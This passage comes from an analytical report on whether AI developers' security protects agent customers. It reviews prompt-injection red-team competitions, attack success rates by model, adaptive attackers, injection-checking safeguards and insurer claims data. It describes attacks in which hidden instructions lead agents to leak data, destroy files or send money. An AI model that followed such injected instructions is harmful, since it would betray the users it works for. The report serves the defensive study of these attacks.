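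The model's weaknesses can also be expensive. IBM reports that prompt injection attacks cost the affected organisations $5.89 million on average, second only to attacks that extract a model's private training data, at $6.07 million. IBM doesn't say how many organisations these averages cover, so a few large losses could account for them.

Overall, IBM's evidence weakens but does not refute the premise that users are harmed mainly through the developer's systems. The attacks on agents described so far add to the case against it. The thefts involving LiteLLM, postmark-mcp and Drift all went through suppliers other than the model developer, and a customer of the most secure model developer in the world would have been just as exposed.

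### Where the developer decides the outcome

Customers can do little to prevent some kinds of harm, which depend mainly on the developer's choices. The clearest case is the theft of data that the developer stores. This data may include conversations and API keys, which OpenAI's users did not lose in the Mixpanel incident. If a thief took the invoicing firm's conversations from the developer's servers, the firm's narrow permissions and pinned packages would not help. The firm could only have limited the loss by sending the developer less data.

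A break-in of this kind could also affect every customer at once. Harm through developers' systems might therefore be almost absent from surveys for several years and then exceed all other harm in a single week. IBM's study covers one year of breaches, so it could easily miss such a rare event.

The developer also controls updates. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But an attacker who takes over a developer's update system can use it to spread malware. Automatic updates therefore make users more dependent on the developer's internal security.

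Default permissions may be the developer's most important choice, because many customers never change them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes "auto mode", now the default in Claude Code. One part checks the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both. Customers who keep the default get this protection, but an organisation that builds its own agent program around the same model may have to supply similar safeguards itself.

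OpenAI's tests show how much the surrounding product can change a model's behaviour. The company put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorised payments. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user. OpenAI's users get this policy by default.

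| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was already much lower. Good defaults can therefore make up for part of a model's weakness, and they matter less for a better model. The rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult cases, so they are much higher than a customer should expect in ordinary work.

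Many developers leave protection to the customer. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents for the security company Adversa AI and found that controls for containing an agent are often switched off by default, optional or available only in a paid plan. They recommend scoring each agent both as the vendor ships it and as the customer has configured it, because the two scores can differ by more than the scores of whole categories of agent do. They calculate that running an agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. This figure comes from their scoring formula, not from counts of actual breaches.

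Buyers can't easily check such protections in advance. Public evidence, such as published research or code that outsiders could inspect, supported only 17% of the credit that Neelou and colleagues gave agents for their defences. For the rest, buyers would have to trust the developer or test the agent themselves.

Developers that run marketplaces also decide who may publish add-ons and how thoroughly to check them. A careful customer can read each add-on, but must wait for the developer to fix a flaw in the installer.

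A company's response to one security flaw may not predict its response to another. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell while Microsoft's Copilot still had no fix, but it took almost six months to repair its Git server and declined to make the change OX Security wanted to MCP's software development kits.

The developer's security therefore protects users mostly through the product. Customers can benefit from safe defaults and quick fixes every day, while the security of the developer's own servers matters mainly when someone attacks them, which is rare.

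### Published tests of resistance to prompt injection

Several tests compare how well different developers' models resist prompt injection. Most of the results come from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several developers. Participants hide instructions in material an agent will read, to try to make the agent leak data, destroy files or send money. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

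*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of an early competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on models from several developers.

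Gray Swan also collects attacks that worked on several models into a fixed test. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the test's scenarios. Anthropic used 1,804 attacks in September 2026 and OpenAI used 1,810. Most of the attacks came from the same competitions, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts | Protection during the test |
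|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% | General misuse filters, but none specific to prompt injection |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% | The same |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% | The same |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% | OpenAI's safeguards switched on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% | Whatever Google's public service applies |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% | Not specified |

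Most of the other models in Anthropic's comparison had attack success rates between 24% and 53%. The misuse filters passed a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. This does not explain Fable 5.1's low rate, because attacks had about the same low success rate whichever model answered.

However, a fixed set of attacks may favour newer models. The competition's organisers share attack data with the developers, who can use it to train their next models. Anthropic left out some of its older models because participants had tailored attacks to them, which would have made those models look worse than ones nobody had targeted. A criminal could write new attacks for the latest model that are not in the test.

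Anthropic also published a harder test with an attacker that could adapt. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against newer models. The probes in the table are Anthropic's checks for injected instructions in tool results. All four models used step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with probes |
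|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result in the fixed test but was far weaker than Claude Sonnet 5 in the adaptive test. The adaptive attacker's success rate was about 30 times as high against Fable 5.1 as against Sonnet 5, although Anthropic made both models. In Fable 5.1's coding scenarios, an attacker in the fixed test had only a 0.3% chance of success within 15 attempts, while the adaptive attacker eventually succeeded in 31 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact task in advance and risk detection if they try 200 times.

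The type of task matters just as much. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The invoicing firm would learn little from a developer's average if its own agent worked mainly by clicking through web pages.

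Tests by outsiders also favour Anthropic's models. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models from several developers and judged an average of 19.6% of attacks successful. The rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% for a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These are small or older models, so the figures don't describe each company's best models. In August, F5 (2026), which sells security products, ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security. It ranked xAI's Grok 4.5 last among the models it had just added.

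An agent can resist an attack and still complete fewer of its tasks. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. If the invoicing firm used that model, a dishonest customer might fail to steal any addresses but still stop the agent from handling tickets.

In OpenAI's internal tests, its models became much better at resisting hidden instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the models may be better prepared for GPT-Red than for a person trying new attacks. TechRepublic notes that these rates are the share of test attacks that succeeded, not the probability of a breach.

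Anthropic's models have resisted prompt injection better than most in several tests, but the ranking can change with every release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for its September models two months later. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a new three-week Gray Swan contest that offers large prizes for attacks on complete agent products. The contest's results should be closer to what customers face than those of earlier tests.

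Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would prevent only some of the harm. In ROGUE-AI's replications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm under prompt injection but did harm in most sessions with a malicious component. A firm that chose it for that resistance would still have to check every skill it installed.

### Insurers' claims by vendor

Insurers know which security and network products many of their customers use, and which customers later claim for an attack. They can therefore compare vendors by claims per policy-year (one customer insured for one year). Nobody has yet published equivalent evidence for agents.

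At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) draws on more than 100,000 policy-years from 2021 to early 2025. In the insurer's data, businesses that used Cisco or Citrix virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to a company's network from outside, were nearly seven times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with no detectable VPN. TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools* adds figures of 5.8 times for SonicWall, 5.5 for Palo Alto and 5.3 for Fortinet.

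These numbers suggest that the choice of product can matter a great deal to customers. The five vendors are fairly close to one another, though, and the difference is greater between businesses that ran any VPN on their own premises and those with a cloud-based VPN or none, which had no VPN device to attack. The first group was 3.7 times as likely to suffer ransomware. A firm worried about ransomware might gain more by changing the type of product than by switching between these vendors.

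Company size could explain part of the difference. The insurer Coalition found that 5.72% of businesses with more than $100 million in revenue made a claim, compared with 1.21% of those with less than $25 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Larger firms are more likely to have their own VPN devices. If every firm with a device were large and every firm without one were small, size alone could make firms with a device 4.7 times as likely to make a claim. Both groups are mixed, so the real effect must be smaller, but At-Bay's adjustment for how common each product is would not remove it.

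Attackers' preferences can also change a vendor's record quickly. In 2024, Cisco and Citrix had the highest risk in At-Bay's ranking. In 2025, the criminal group Akira concentrated on SonicWall devices, which At-Bay (2026) found in 86% of the group's attacks. At-Bay's security chief, Adam Tyra, concluded that a business's ransomware risk depended more on whether it used a specific type of network appliance than on its industry, size or security budget. A customer who switched to SonicWall because of the 2024 ranking would have become more exposed to Akira's attacks.

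At-Bay's email figures are a closer match for hosted agents, because the vendor runs the service in both cases. Google Workspace customers had fewer email-related claims than Microsoft 365 customers for the third year in a row. But the claim rate for Google customers still more than tripled in a year, so using the safer vendor did not keep their risk low. Email fraud also depends on whether an employee checks a suspicious request before paying it, which neither Google nor Microsoft controls.

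Well-regarded security products did not always protect their buyers either, as 60% of Akira's victims had leading software for detecting attacks on their computers. At-Bay reports that the only businesses to avoid full encryption of their files also had people monitoring the alerts around the clock. At-Bay sells that monitoring service, so it has an interest in the result. The 60% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the businesses that escaped attack used the same software.

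At-Bay's claims data supports the idea that a vendor's product affects its customers' safety. At-Bay compared the products customers used but didn't measure how well each vendor protected its own offices and servers, so the data doesn't show that better-protected vendors have safer customers.

### A study that would answer the question

An insurer could run a similar study for agents. It would record which developer's agent each customer uses, the agent's version, permissions and connected services, and the size of the customer's business. It would then follow the customers for several years and count confirmed harm, with thefts and accidents counted separately. For each case, investigators would have to establish whether the harm came through the developer's systems, the agent product, the model, an outside component or the customer's own settings.

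The researchers would also need to rate the developers before any harm occurred, or they might call a developer insecure because its customers had suffered. They could use independent audits to rate the developer's own systems, inspect the product's default settings, and test the model with adaptive attacks. Separate ratings would show which kind of security is associated with fewer losses.

The study would have to be large, because breaches of agents are probably uncommon. Suppose 1% of one developer's customers suffer harm in a year, compared with 0.5% of another's. Researchers would need about 4,700 organisation-years of data for each developer to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At-Bay insures close to 40,000 businesses. If a fifth of them ran agents, split evenly between two developers, collecting enough data would take a little over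 a year. If the rates were 0.4% and 0.2%, it would take about three years.

Customers who choose a careful developer may be more careful themselves, so a simple comparison would still mislead. Researchers could compare businesses of similar size with similar permissions, or follow the same businesses before and after they change developer. Developers could provide better evidence on product design by giving a random half of new customers stricter default permissions. Any difference in harm between the two halves would be due to the defaults or to chance.

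None of this would show how much a developer's protection of its own servers matters. One break-in could harm thousands of customers on the same day, so those customers would count as a single observation. Researchers would need records from many developers over many years, including breaches that companies would prefer not to disclose.
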